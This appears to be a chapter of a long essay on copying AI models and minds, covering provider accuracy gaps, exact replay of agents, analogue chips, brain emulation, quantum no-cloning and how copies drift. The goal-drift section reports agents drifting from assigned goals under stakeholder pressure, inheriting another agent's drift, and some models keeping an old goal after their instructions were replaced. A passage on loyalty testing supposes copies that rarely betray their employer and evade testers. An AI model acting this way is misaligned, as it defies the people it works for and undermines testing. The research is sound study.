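Rounding changes what a copy writes without making it worse on average, but companies that run a model for customers can make other changes that reduce its accuracy. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the official weights itself and compares other companies' services with the result. *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 15 providers of an open-weight OpenAI model in autumn 2026. Ten reached between 97 and 104 percent of the reference accuracy, and three reached between 90 and 93 percent. Together AI reached 81 percent and Google Vertex 78 percent. Scores above 100 percent are probably due to chance. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes lost accuracy to compressed weights, custom low-level code, tuning for speed, and bugs.

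The differences were larger just after the model's release. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports scores on the 2025 AIME from 36.7 to 93.3 percent. The lowest score came from a company that sells highly compressed models, so its weights were not a bit-exact copy. Microsoft's Azure service scored 80 percent because old software ignored the setting for how much the model reasons. When Microsoft updated the software, the score rose to 93.3 percent.

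A mistake in the prompt can do even more damage. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, another program for serving models. A set of 4,000 requests led to 1,286 successful tool calls on Moonshot's own service, but only 218 on the engineer's copy. One cause was that vLLM had dropped a setting, so the prompt ended without the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. Another was that an empty message appeared in the prompt as a fragment of computer code. After Moonshot and the engineer corrected the formatting, the copy made about 1,000 successful calls. Part of the remaining gap came from a filter on Moonshot's service that stops the model from calling tools the user has not offered and, like the prompt formatting, is not part of the weights.

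Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls differences between the company's own service and those of other providers "widespread". Moonshot now publishes tests that providers can use to check their copies of its models. The tests cover reading images, long mathematical answers and tool calls, and take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

A developer can have similar trouble with its own model. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. It aims for the same quality of answer on all of them, which is a functional standard and does not require the same bits. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how it fell short in August and September 2025:

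- It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour.
- A faulty setting on Google's chips occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- A change to the code that picks tokens exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. The software sometimes discarded the most probable token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

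Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so users' complaints could not be traced to any one cause.

Instructions also affect how a copy behaves. InfoQ (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic told Claude to limit its final responses to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later found a 3 percent drop in quality in two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

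These cases help explain why people sometimes suspect that copies of a model are worse than the original. Copies can be worse, but in these cases the faults were in the software and settings around the model, or in weights that someone had deliberately compressed. Engineers could fix them without retraining.

A customer can often tell such changes from harmless rounding. Karvonen and colleagues give a provider's text to a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, and check at each position whether the copy would have picked the same token. More than 98 percent of tokens match, and where they differ, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Compressing the weights to 4 bits produces a clearly different pattern, which the method detects almost perfectly from 300 tokens. The 98 percent figure applies when both copies read the same preceding text, and they would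 soon diverge if each continued from its own output.

### What it takes to replay an agent

Replaying a whole agent exactly requires controlling all of these sources of variation, along with everything the agent encounters while it works. The table adapts a list by Hydari and Iqbal, who sort the sources into layers, from the choice of tokens to the business process around the agent.

| What must match | How an operator can arrange it | What can go wrong |
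|---|---|---|
| The weights | Compare hashes and use the same number format | A provider compresses the weights |
| Everything the model reads | Save the full prompt, with hidden instructions, memory and retrieved documents | The template inserts today's date |
| The arithmetic | Use the same chips and software, and fix the order of every sum | Other users' requests change the batch size |
| The choice of tokens | Use the same temperature, decoding software and random-number state | Old software ignores a setting |
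| The agent program | Keep the same version, retry rules and time limits | A slow reply triggers a second attempt |
| Tools and surroundings | Play back recorded replies, including the time of day | A web page or database changes |

An operator with its own servers can do all of this. A customer who rents access to a model usually cannot, because the provider decides which chips to use and how to group requests, and setting a seed does not control either.

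Recording what the agent did is much easier than making it do the same thing again. If the operator saves every token and every tool reply, an auditor can follow the whole run without running the model. But to find out what the agent would have done if one reply had been different, someone has to run the model again, and then the conditions in the table matter.

*LLM-42* (Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates text at full speed and periodically checks it against a slower calculation that always gives the same result. If the two disagree, the system goes back and corrects the text. It does this extra computation only for requests that need exact repeatability.

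### When a functional copy is enough

Engineers want exact replay when debugging, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a fix worked or the rounding happened to differ on that run. Banks and hospitals may need it for audits.

Identical behavior also helps in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task. One program generates the attempts, and another recalculates how probable each token was to adjust the weights. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) explains that the two programs may add numbers in different orders and so disagree about the probabilities, even though they use the same weights. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's performance collapsed partway through training when this disagreement was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched in every bit, and also when they differed but a standard statistical correction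 compensated for the difference.

Most work, including the copied engineer's, needs only a functional copy. The original would not write the same program twice either, and some variety can be useful.

Variation complicates Shulman's proposal to test some copies for loyalty and apply the results to the rest. If a copy's behaviour depends partly on random draws and rounding, a copy with the same dispositions as the original does the same things equally often, and a tester has to estimate how often. In the Feynman experiment, eight of 1,000 answers had the rarer wording. If a copy betrayed its employer at that rate, a tester who ran 100 trials would have about a 45 percent chance of never seeing a betrayal. Making the copies exactly repeatable would not solve this, because a copy that passed a test would certainly pass the same test again but might still fail one with a slightly different prompt.

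## Whether a mind tied to a brain or an analogue chip could be copied

The copies compared so far ran on digital chips, which may round differently but can all use the same weights. A digital circuit treats any voltage in one range as 0 and any voltage in another as 1, so small irregularities in its components normally have no effect. An analogue chip calculates with the voltages themselves, so irregularities affect its answers, and the weights it learns may work only on that chip. Hinton calls computation that is tied to one device in this way "mortal computation".

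### Weights as physical quantities

Many analogue AI chips store each weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through a component. The components sit where the rows and columns of a grid of wires cross. If row i carries a voltage Vᵢ, and the component joining it to column j has conductance Gᵢⱼ, the current in column j is

Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ Vᵢ

Each component multiplies and each column wire adds, so the grid does the main calculation of a network layer in one step.

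Setting a conductance precisely is difficult. The equipment adjusts it slightly, measures it, and repeats until it is close enough. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) compares stopping within 2 percent of the target with stopping within 0.2 percent, which takes more attempts. The conductance shifts again after the equipment stops adjusting it.

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) adds that components differ from chip to chip, pick up noise and wear out with repeated writing. It concludes that engineers cannot simply train a network once and copy its weights from one chip to another. They have to train or at least fine-tune the network on the system that will run it, and may have to do so again as the weights drift.

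Tuning a network to one chip can make a copy on another chip worse. Suppose a network needs a weight of 1, but the component on chip A passes 10 percent too much current. Learning on chip A will settle on about 0.91, because 0.91 × 1.1 is about 1. If the matching component on chip B passes 10 percent too little, the copied setting gives 0.91 × 0.9, or about 0.82, whereas the untuned setting of 1 would have given 0.9, which is closer to the intended 1.

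If every component is equally likely to be 10 percent too strong or too weak, tuning chip A reduces its average squared error from 0.01 to zero, but copying the tuned settings to other chips raises their error from 0.01 to about 0.02. *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (2026) derives the same trade-off for chips that compute with quantum states of light. When the variations are small and average out to zero, the best correction for one chip increases the error on others by as much as it reduces the error on that chip.

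### Moving a network between chips

The most direct evidence from physical chips shows modest differences between a network in software and its copies in hardware. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built one small network into ten chips, with its weights fixed as the sizes of capacitors. They tested five of the chips on 4,078 tiny pictures of arrows, ten times each. The software version had scored 98.65 percent, and the chips averaged between 0.84 and 2.18 percentage points lower. In every test, 90.3 percent of the pictures got the same answer as in software. The others tended to be pictures that made some neuron compare two nearly equal voltages, much as rounding changes a language model's text only where two tokens are nearly tied.

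Other designs are more delicate. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a network in software to read handwritten digits, then loaded it onto a chip that computes with light. Accuracy fell from 98 to 80 percent, and to as low as 7 percent, worse than guessing, when they varied the chip's temperature between 21°C and 23°C.

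They then changed the training. Ordinary training looks for settings θ that make the error L as small as possible. Theirs minimises

L(θ) + α‖∂L/∂θ‖

where the second term measures how quickly the error changes when the settings do, and α determines how much that matters. This favours settings that still work when they are slightly wrong. The same chip then scored 97 percent.

Both of these experiments start from software, so the developer still has the original weights in a file. Hinton's case is harder because the network learns on one device and has to move to another. Xu and colleagues simulated this move too. A network tuned to one device scored 92.3 percent on that device, but only 58.6 percent on other devices when the variation between them was large. A network trained with their method scored 96.1 percent on its original device and 95.2 percent on others. The journal version, *Physical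 neural networks using sharpness-aware training* (2026), extends the method to compressing, reconstructing and generating images.

A network that learns on analogue hardware does not have to be mortal, meaning tied to the one device it learned on. Engineers can train it to tolerate the hardware's irregularities, though this gives up some of what Hinton hoped to gain by exploiting them.

Researchers have used simulations to test ways of repairing networks after copying them onto analogue chips. *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) copied weights from software into an electronic circuit designed to learn on the chip. The copy scored 93.3 percent with well-matched transistors, but the median score was 76.7 percent with badly matched ones. Gao and Zheng (2026), in *LCAP*, loaded a digit-reading network onto 30 simulated light-based chips. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in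 situ training* (2026) tested a similar network of 1,796 weights.

The fourth study is the only one with large language models. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, worked with models of up to 14 billion weights. They rewrite each layer in an equivalent form that suits the analogue grid better. If H is a rotation, which HᵀH = I undoes, then

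Wx = (WHᵀ)(Hx)

The grid stores WHᵀ instead of W and receives Hx instead of x. The exact answer is the same, but the hardware's errors do less harm.

| Network | Right after copying | Correction | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, four worst copies | 53–63% | Retraining on each circuit | 88–96% |
| Gao and Zheng, average of 30 chips | 80.4% | One correction shared by all chips | 92.7% |
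| The same chips | 92.7% | A further correction from 32 measurements of each chip | 93.4% |
| *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* | 83.5% | Brief fine-tuning on the simulated hardware | 95.5% |
| Karfakis and Gupta, Phi-4 language model | 27.0% | Rewritten layers and shared calibration, with no retraining | 72.2% |

The language model ended within 2.2 points of its digital accuracy. In Gao and Zheng's results, the shared correction accounted for most of the improvement, which would make it easier to produce many copies. But they designed their simulated chips to share a quarter of the variation in one main source of error, and real chips may share less.

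Corrections may also need repeating. *Beyond Noise* (2026), which used a real analogue chip, BrainScaleS-2, found that changes in temperature lowered accuracy in ways that noise alone could not explain. Recalibrating the chip near its expected operating temperature helped.

Nearly all these networks are tiny. Momeni, Rahmani and Scellier (2025), in *Training of physical neural networks*, describe the field as confined to small laboratory demonstrations. Nobody has trained anything close to a human-level system on analogue hardware, so nobody knows how much such a system would lose if it were moved to other hardware.

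### Getting a mind out of its hardware

If someone built such a system and it learned everything on one analogue chip, the obvious way to copy it would be to read out the weights. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) points out that equipment can write a weight accurately only if it can also read it accurately. Engineers can therefore read any chip they can program precisely. They can then store the readings in a digital file, so the reading errors happen only once.

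Copying the settings alone is not enough, because they include corrections for the first chip's faults. In the earlier example, the engineer needs to know that chip A's setting of 0.91 acts like a weight of 1, and that chip B needs a setting of 1.11 to do the same. Any fault in either chip that the engineer fails to measure can make the copy inexact.

If a chip has no circuits for reading its weights, an engineer could infer them from its behaviour. People discussing Hinton's idea online have suggested adding a few connections to measure what passes between layers, then changing one input at a time. In a layer that only multiplies and adds, switching on a single input reveals all the weights attached to it. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights but would need only 10,000 measurements. At a million measurements a second, that would take a hundredth of a second,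 or one second if each measurement were repeated 100 times to reduce random errors tenfold.

The extra connections are the proposal's weak point. Ulmann and colleagues explain that converting analogue signals to digital ones can use more energy and space than the analogue calculation, so an ideal chip would convert only the final output. The most efficient chips would therefore be the hardest to read.

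Probing is much slower without those connections. Testing each of the network's 1,796 weights separately would take 3,592 runs, two per weight, for each round of adjustments. At a million runs a second, one round for a trillion-weight system would take 23 days. The study instead changed all the weights at once in random directions, which needs far fewer runs but gives a rougher answer.

The online proposal's supporters guess that a few hundred researchers could solve the copying problem in a few years, a small effort compared with creating a human-level machine. The owner of the only such machine would have a strong incentive to make a second one.

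Distillation avoids reading the weights altogether. An engineer trains a second system, called the student, to imitate the outputs of the first, called the teacher. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a network that looks at a picture and answers "dog" with a probability of 90 percent, "wolf" with 6, "fox" with 2 and "cat" with 0.01. The small probabilities are useful because they show the student that this dog looks much more like a wolf than a cat. If the teacher's probabilities are pᵢ and the student's are qᵢ, training reduces

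Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

which is zero only when the two agree completely. Lyu et al. (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, treat this as a security problem, because a thief can reproduce what a model does without ever seeing its weights or design.

The student learns only what the teacher's answers reveal. If the teacher had a disposition that appeared on one prompt in a million, 100,000 training prompts would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. The student may also reach the same answers by a different route and then behave differently in new situations. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) tries to prevent this by also training the student to match the activity inside chosen parts of the teacher. That requires some access to the teacher's internal workings, which a sealed analogue chip would not allow.

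In *Hinton* (2023), a LessWrong post, a user called the gears to ascension suggests combining scanning with distillation. An engineer would scan the chip, build an inexact copy, and then train the copy to imitate the original. This should work better than distillation alone, since the copy would start out close to the original. The user accepts that the copy would lose small details if the original had learned to use its own hardware's errors, but doubts that this matters much. A functional copy would need those details only if they affected ability or dispositions, which the engineer could test.

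Another commenter asks why anyone would want hardware that prevents a model from being copied. The commenter expects the ability to duplicate a model to be worth more than the savings, unless the hardware were several orders of magnitude cheaper.

### What a brain scan would have to capture

A brain is much harder to copy, because nobody designed it to be read. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

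The diary model is a kind of distillation, and it fails because a diary contains far less information than its writer's brain. An emulation needs data from inside the brain. Researchers would record the activity of a living animal's neurons. They would then preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. AI would trace the neurons from slice to slice, and people would correct the errors. This process destroys the brain, so researchers could not later record anything they had missed about how it worked.

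The result is a connectome, a map of the synapses, or connections, between neurons. People disagree about whether such a map would be enough to emulate a brain. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. Hormones, other signalling chemicals, direct electrical links between neurons, and the brain's non-neuronal cells may matter too. Some people would also include the rest of the body, though a rough substitute for much of it may be enough, since people with severe spinal injuries remain recognisably themselves.

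Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle which details are necessary, and results so far are mixed. Models based on the fruit fly's connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming, so the wiring carries a lot of information. But the worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and although researchers published its first connectome in 1986, models of it still reproduce only particular behaviours.

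To keep learning, a copied brain would also need synapses that change, as a living brain's do. In the discussion of *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*, a commenter wonders whether a human emulation with frozen synapses would behave like a language model with fixed weights, able to hold a conversation but not to form lasting memories. Another commenter suggests simulating the brain's fast processes directly and adding patches, based on real experiments, wherever the emulation goes wrong. That would require less understanding than designing a mind, but more than copying a file.

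### How far brain mapping has got

The table is based mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten whole connectomes | About half of the neurons | Some behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brains imaged, tracing still under way | About 80 percent of the brain | Eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
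| Fruit fly | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons | Neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | About a million neurons, 1 percent of the brain | Large simulations of the cortex |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of the brain | Tiny regions in patients | Human-scale tests with simplified neurons |

Even the human cubic millimetre is mostly unchecked. When the report appeared, people had fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

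In September 2026, Google and the research centre HHMI Janelia announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*). The map has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. Within days, a developer had connected a simulation of the network to the video game Doom. The developer chose which neurons would move the player and fire the gun, and the map leaves out much of the cells' electrical and chemical behaviour, so the simulation was less of a digital fly than it sounds.

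Simulations of the mouse brain show a similar gap between size and fidelity. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections, so it models mouse cortex in general. Copying a particular mouse, including what it had learned, would require a scan of that mouse's brain.

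Mapping is becoming much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now suggests a mouse map would take five years and cost $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. It credits a gel that swells brain tissue to 20 times its size, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better AI for tracing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would cost about $86 billion.

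Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least a billion times as much as the 2-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model. Transferring the images over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take more than 5,000 years, or about 40 years with the best compression the researchers report.

But researchers would need the images only once, to build the first emulation. Although building it would be extraordinarily difficult, they could then copy it with an ordinary file transfer. A fairly simple model of a mouse neuron takes up an estimated 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons needed the same, a whole emulation would be 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which the same link could transfer in 29 to 57 hours.

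### Quantum states that nobody can copy

One obstacle would remain however good the scanners became. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics shows that no device can copy every unknown quantum state. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in a state written |0⟩, a state written |1⟩, or a combination of the two:

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

Suppose that a machine copies the two basic states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, which means that their effect on a combination is the same combination of their separate effects. Given the combined state, the machine must therefore produce

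a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

but two independent copies would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

These are the same only if a or b is zero, so the machine fails on every true combination.

Measuring the quantum state first does not help. *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain* (Gidney, 2016) explains this with a photon, whose polarisation can point in any direction. Measuring it with a polarising filter gives only one of two results, along the filter's direction or perpendicular to it, and changes the photon's polarisation to match the result, so the original direction is lost.

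The no-cloning theorem could prevent a mind from being copied only if the mind depended on unknown quantum states, which most neuroscientists doubt. The theorem allows moving an unknown state from one place to another, making any number of systems in a known state, and copying the 0s and 1s that make up a digital file.

Gidney argues that even a brain that did depend on such states might be copied. A hidden quantum detail that never influences anything cannot matter to who you are or what you can do. To influence behaviour, it has to interact with the rest of the world in a way that amounts to a measurement, and a measurement reveals something about the state. Gidney's copier would work as follows:

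1. It scans the brain and moves the important qubits into a quantum computer, without copying them.
2. It keeps a table, called a density matrix, of everything known about those qubits. At first the table records complete ignorance.
3. It runs the brain. Whatever happens to the qubits, it applies the same operation to the table, and whenever the brain measures a qubit, it records the result.
4. It waits until the table describes the real state almost exactly, and then makes copies from the table.

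A single photon can be copied after one measurement. Once the brain has measured the photon as horizontal, the photon is horizontal, and the copier can make any number of horizontal photons. The photon's earlier state is lost, but the original brain no longer has it either. Gidney suggests that anything still unmeasured after a month probably has little effect on who you are.

Gidney also describes two things that could prevent a brain from being copied this way. The table for n qubits has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, so for 40 qubits it would have about 10²⁴ entries, more than any existing computer could store. A brain might also keep acquiring new qubits entangled with something outside the computer, such as another brain. Their states would depend partly on a system the copier does not control, so the table would never be complete. Both are thought experiments. Gidney argues that no-cloning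 alone does not settle whether a brain could be copied, and a functional copy would not need the exact quantum state anyway if some other state produced the same behaviour equally often.

### Copying a person and copying an ability

Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, argues that nobody can copy a conscious state or return it to an earlier one, even if the physics of the brain is ordinary. Knight starts by supposing that some physical state produces your conscious state, including the fact that it is yours, and that someone could reproduce that physical state elsewhere. Two copies very far apart would soon diverge, if only through random quantum events, and Knight holds that one person cannot have both experiences. Knight also rejects the answer that only the first copy is you, because according to special relativity, observers moving at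 different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first.

Many philosophers would reject the assumption that a person cannot split in two. Knight replies that their usual arguments start by imagining copied brains, and so assume that brains can be copied, which is the point in dispute. But a contradiction shows only that at least one assumption is false, and the assumption that a person cannot split seems at least as doubtful as the assumption that copying is possible.

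Knight asks whether the copy would be you. In one of the paper's examples, a travel agent offers a week in Tahiti for you for $10,000, for an exact copy of you for $6,000, or for a copy that merely looks, talks and acts like you for $2,000. You might well refuse the $2,000 offer, but such a copy could be enough for an employer.

### What would apply to a digital system

None of these obstacles would prevent people from copying a human-level system built on ordinary digital chips, because its weights would already be in a file. Even if the system drew random numbers from a quantum device, each number would be ordinary data once the device produced it.

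Developers might still use analogue chips in such a system to save energy. As long as training stayed digital, the master file would survive, though developers would have to calibrate each new chip. The problem Hinton describes would arise only if the system kept learning on the analogue chip and nobody recorded what it had learned.

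## Whether copies stay alike once they run and learn

A bit-exact copy matches its original at the moment of copying. The two then run separately, and each collects its own conversations, mistakes and notes. People describe the later changes as degradation, drift or collapse, words that cover four processes with different causes.

| Process | What changes | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Decline within a long session | Errors and clutter build up in the text the model works from | No |
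| Divergence between copies | Each copy gathers different memories | Only if the copies also learn in their weights |
| Loss across generations | Each new model learns from the previous model's output | Yes, every generation has new weights |
| Ageing | The world and the surrounding software change while the model stays the same | No |

### Decline within a long session

In a long job, most steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, its chance of completing H steps without an error is

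r^H

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of getting through ten steps and a 37 percent chance of getting through 100. It almost never gets through 1,000 unless it notices and corrects its errors.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured this decline in nine models. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time. Seven of the models succeeded every time with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. Across all the tasks, the formula fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Accuracy on individual steps also fell, from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third, so r was not constant.

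The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and current agents complete far longer jobs, so 16 steps is not today's limit. Mittal also tested the cause of the decline, and that result may stay relevant longer. The agents received the same operations one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, or all in a single message. Success fell fastest with the shortened history and at about the same rate in the other two cases. The number of dependent steps seems to have caused the decline, rather than the length of the text.

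Other research does attribute worse performance to long text. *CORVUS* (2026) cites findings that models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, and that longer inputs can lower performance even when the model finds the right passage. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested four flagship models on three sets of search tasks. The models gave up, or gave hesitant wrong answers, long before they ran out of room for more text. Shortening the text helped because the models then kept searching. This result probably differs from Mittal's because a search agent accumulates web pages it no longer needs, whereas Mittal's agents lost their own earlier working when the text was shortened.

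An agent's goals can shift during a session too. *Technical Report* (2025) introduced a simulated investment fund to measure this, and found that all the agents it tested tended to drift under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions instead. If the agent has invested S in stocks that serve its assigned goal and M in stocks that serve the other goal, out of a total budget B, its drift is

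D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/B

which is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero.

Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's full history after it had drifted and had them take over. Several that had stayed on goal when working alone now continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. In another test, they replaced an agent's instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The effect of an inherited history differed greatly in a second setting, a simulated emergency room, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

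A model's manner can drift as well as its goals. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal activity through 100 conversations on each of several topics, with GPT-5 playing the user. The model stayed close to its usual assistant character when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it when discussing emotional problems or AI self-awareness. Older models could be much less steady. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

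None of this alters the weights, so a new instance started from the weight file doesn't have the clutter or the drift, but duplicating an agent in the middle of a job copies them too.

### Copies with different experiences

Two copies that start a job in the same state soon write different notes, because they meet different customers or because rounding differences lead them to pick different words. Those notes then affect what each copy does next.

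Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran the same society of 50 agents ten times from the same start, for about 700 simulated hours in all. The agents shared one set of weights but had different invented characters, and nobody gave them a task. Each agent kept its own written memory and could contact the others through a public feed, private messages or group chats.

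In all ten runs, agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. The pairs differed between runs, but some formed in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' sociability would explain. Of 37 measurements of the society and its members, 32 were stable from run to run. So the shared starting point still clearly influenced the runs after they diverged. The finding that pairs recur is less certain than the others, because it did not hold when Alisch and colleagues changed the model or the set of characters.

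In experiments, when an agent received another agent's memory but kept its own character description, its behaviour moved about 60 percent of the way towards the donor's. Transplanting the character description instead had a slightly smaller effect. An agent restarted inside a running society with another agent's accumulated state behaved like the donor from its next turn.

A few files of notes can affect the behavior of a system with fixed weights as much as the character its developer gave it. Two copies of the same engineer might work quite differently after a year in different firms. The transplants also suggest that an operator could make them work alike again by copying the better one's notes to the other.

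### Training on a model's own output

The idea that copies of copies get worse may come partly from model collapse, in which models get worse by training on text that earlier models wrote. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up from one generation to the next. A finite sample misses rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model.

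Sampling alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose that a model uses a certain phrase in one text out of 1,000, and that its successor trains on 1,000 of its texts. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is

(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 37 percent

If that happens, the successor and the models that follow it have no examples of the phrase to learn from, and rare material is the first to be lost this way.

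In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that language models retrained on their own text were repeating phrases within ten generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the errors stay bounded if developers keep the original data and add the new text to it. A simple case shows why. Suppose that each generation only estimates an average, and that every new batch of data brings an independent error with variance v. If each batch replaces the last, the variance after n generations is nv, which grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the data and shifts the estimate by only 1/k of its error, so the variance is

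v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.65v.

A later experiment suggests that some of the fastest collapses came from reusing the same random seed. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly trained models of 1 to 4 billion weights on 2,100 texts the models had written themselves, and measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. In one model, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when the seed stayed the same, but only to 0.95 when the seed changed each generation.

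The serving program, vLLM, draws a random number q for each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the largest p/q, where p is the token's probability. With a single seed, every text in the batch gets the same draws at the same position, so a token with a small q appears in many unrelated texts. Training makes that token more probable, and in the next generation the same draws favour it again. In four of the experiments, one phrase ended up in at least 99 percent of the texts. Giving each text its own seed kept diversity at or above 0.98 in all seven models that had collapsed.

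Even with proper sampling, five of the eight models drifted gradually, and three became incoherent within three generations while their diversity scores stayed high. So the theory of gradual decline still holds, at least for small models trained only on their own output.

Copying a weight file involves no training, so repeated copying does not cause model collapse, in which models degrade by learning from earlier models' output. Model collapse would be a danger if people reproduced a mind by distilling each new system from the previous one, though they could limit the danger by going back to the first system or its original training data each time.

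### A fixed system in a changing world

A frozen model can become less useful even though its weights stay the same. The company using the refund agent might change its refund policy, rename a database field and start selling products that did not exist during training. *Position* (2026) argues that such changes make continued learning necessary, although agents trained by reinforcement learning typically stop learning on release.

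The software around the model changes too. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested six models with ten kinds of memory system, in 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. The weights stayed fixed within each model. After every session t, the memory system updated its stored memory M with that session's dialogue H:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ; θ)

where U is the procedure that writes the memory and θ its settings, including which model does the writing. Accuracy generally fell as the sessions went on, for four reasons:

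- Summaries dropped details that later turned out to matter.
- Similar entries crowded out the right one, as when an assistant finds another client's budget.
- The agent used an old value after someone had changed it. Questions about the history of a value, such as how often a budget had changed, were especially hard, even with the full record available.
- An operator replaced the model that maintained the memory, and the new one lost facts the old one had kept.

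Replacing the model did little harm to systems that stored the original entries and searched them when needed, but it damaged systems in which a model kept rewriting a summary. Upgrading to a stronger model improved only the stages that the model carried out, so Zhu and colleagues recommend checking whether the agent failed to write, find or use a fact before trying to fix the problem.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes the same problem as a gradual and often unnoticed loss that affects the oldest information first. Zahn and Chana, whose work a later study of agent memory cites, found that summarising lost 60 percent of the facts.

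### Going back to a saved state

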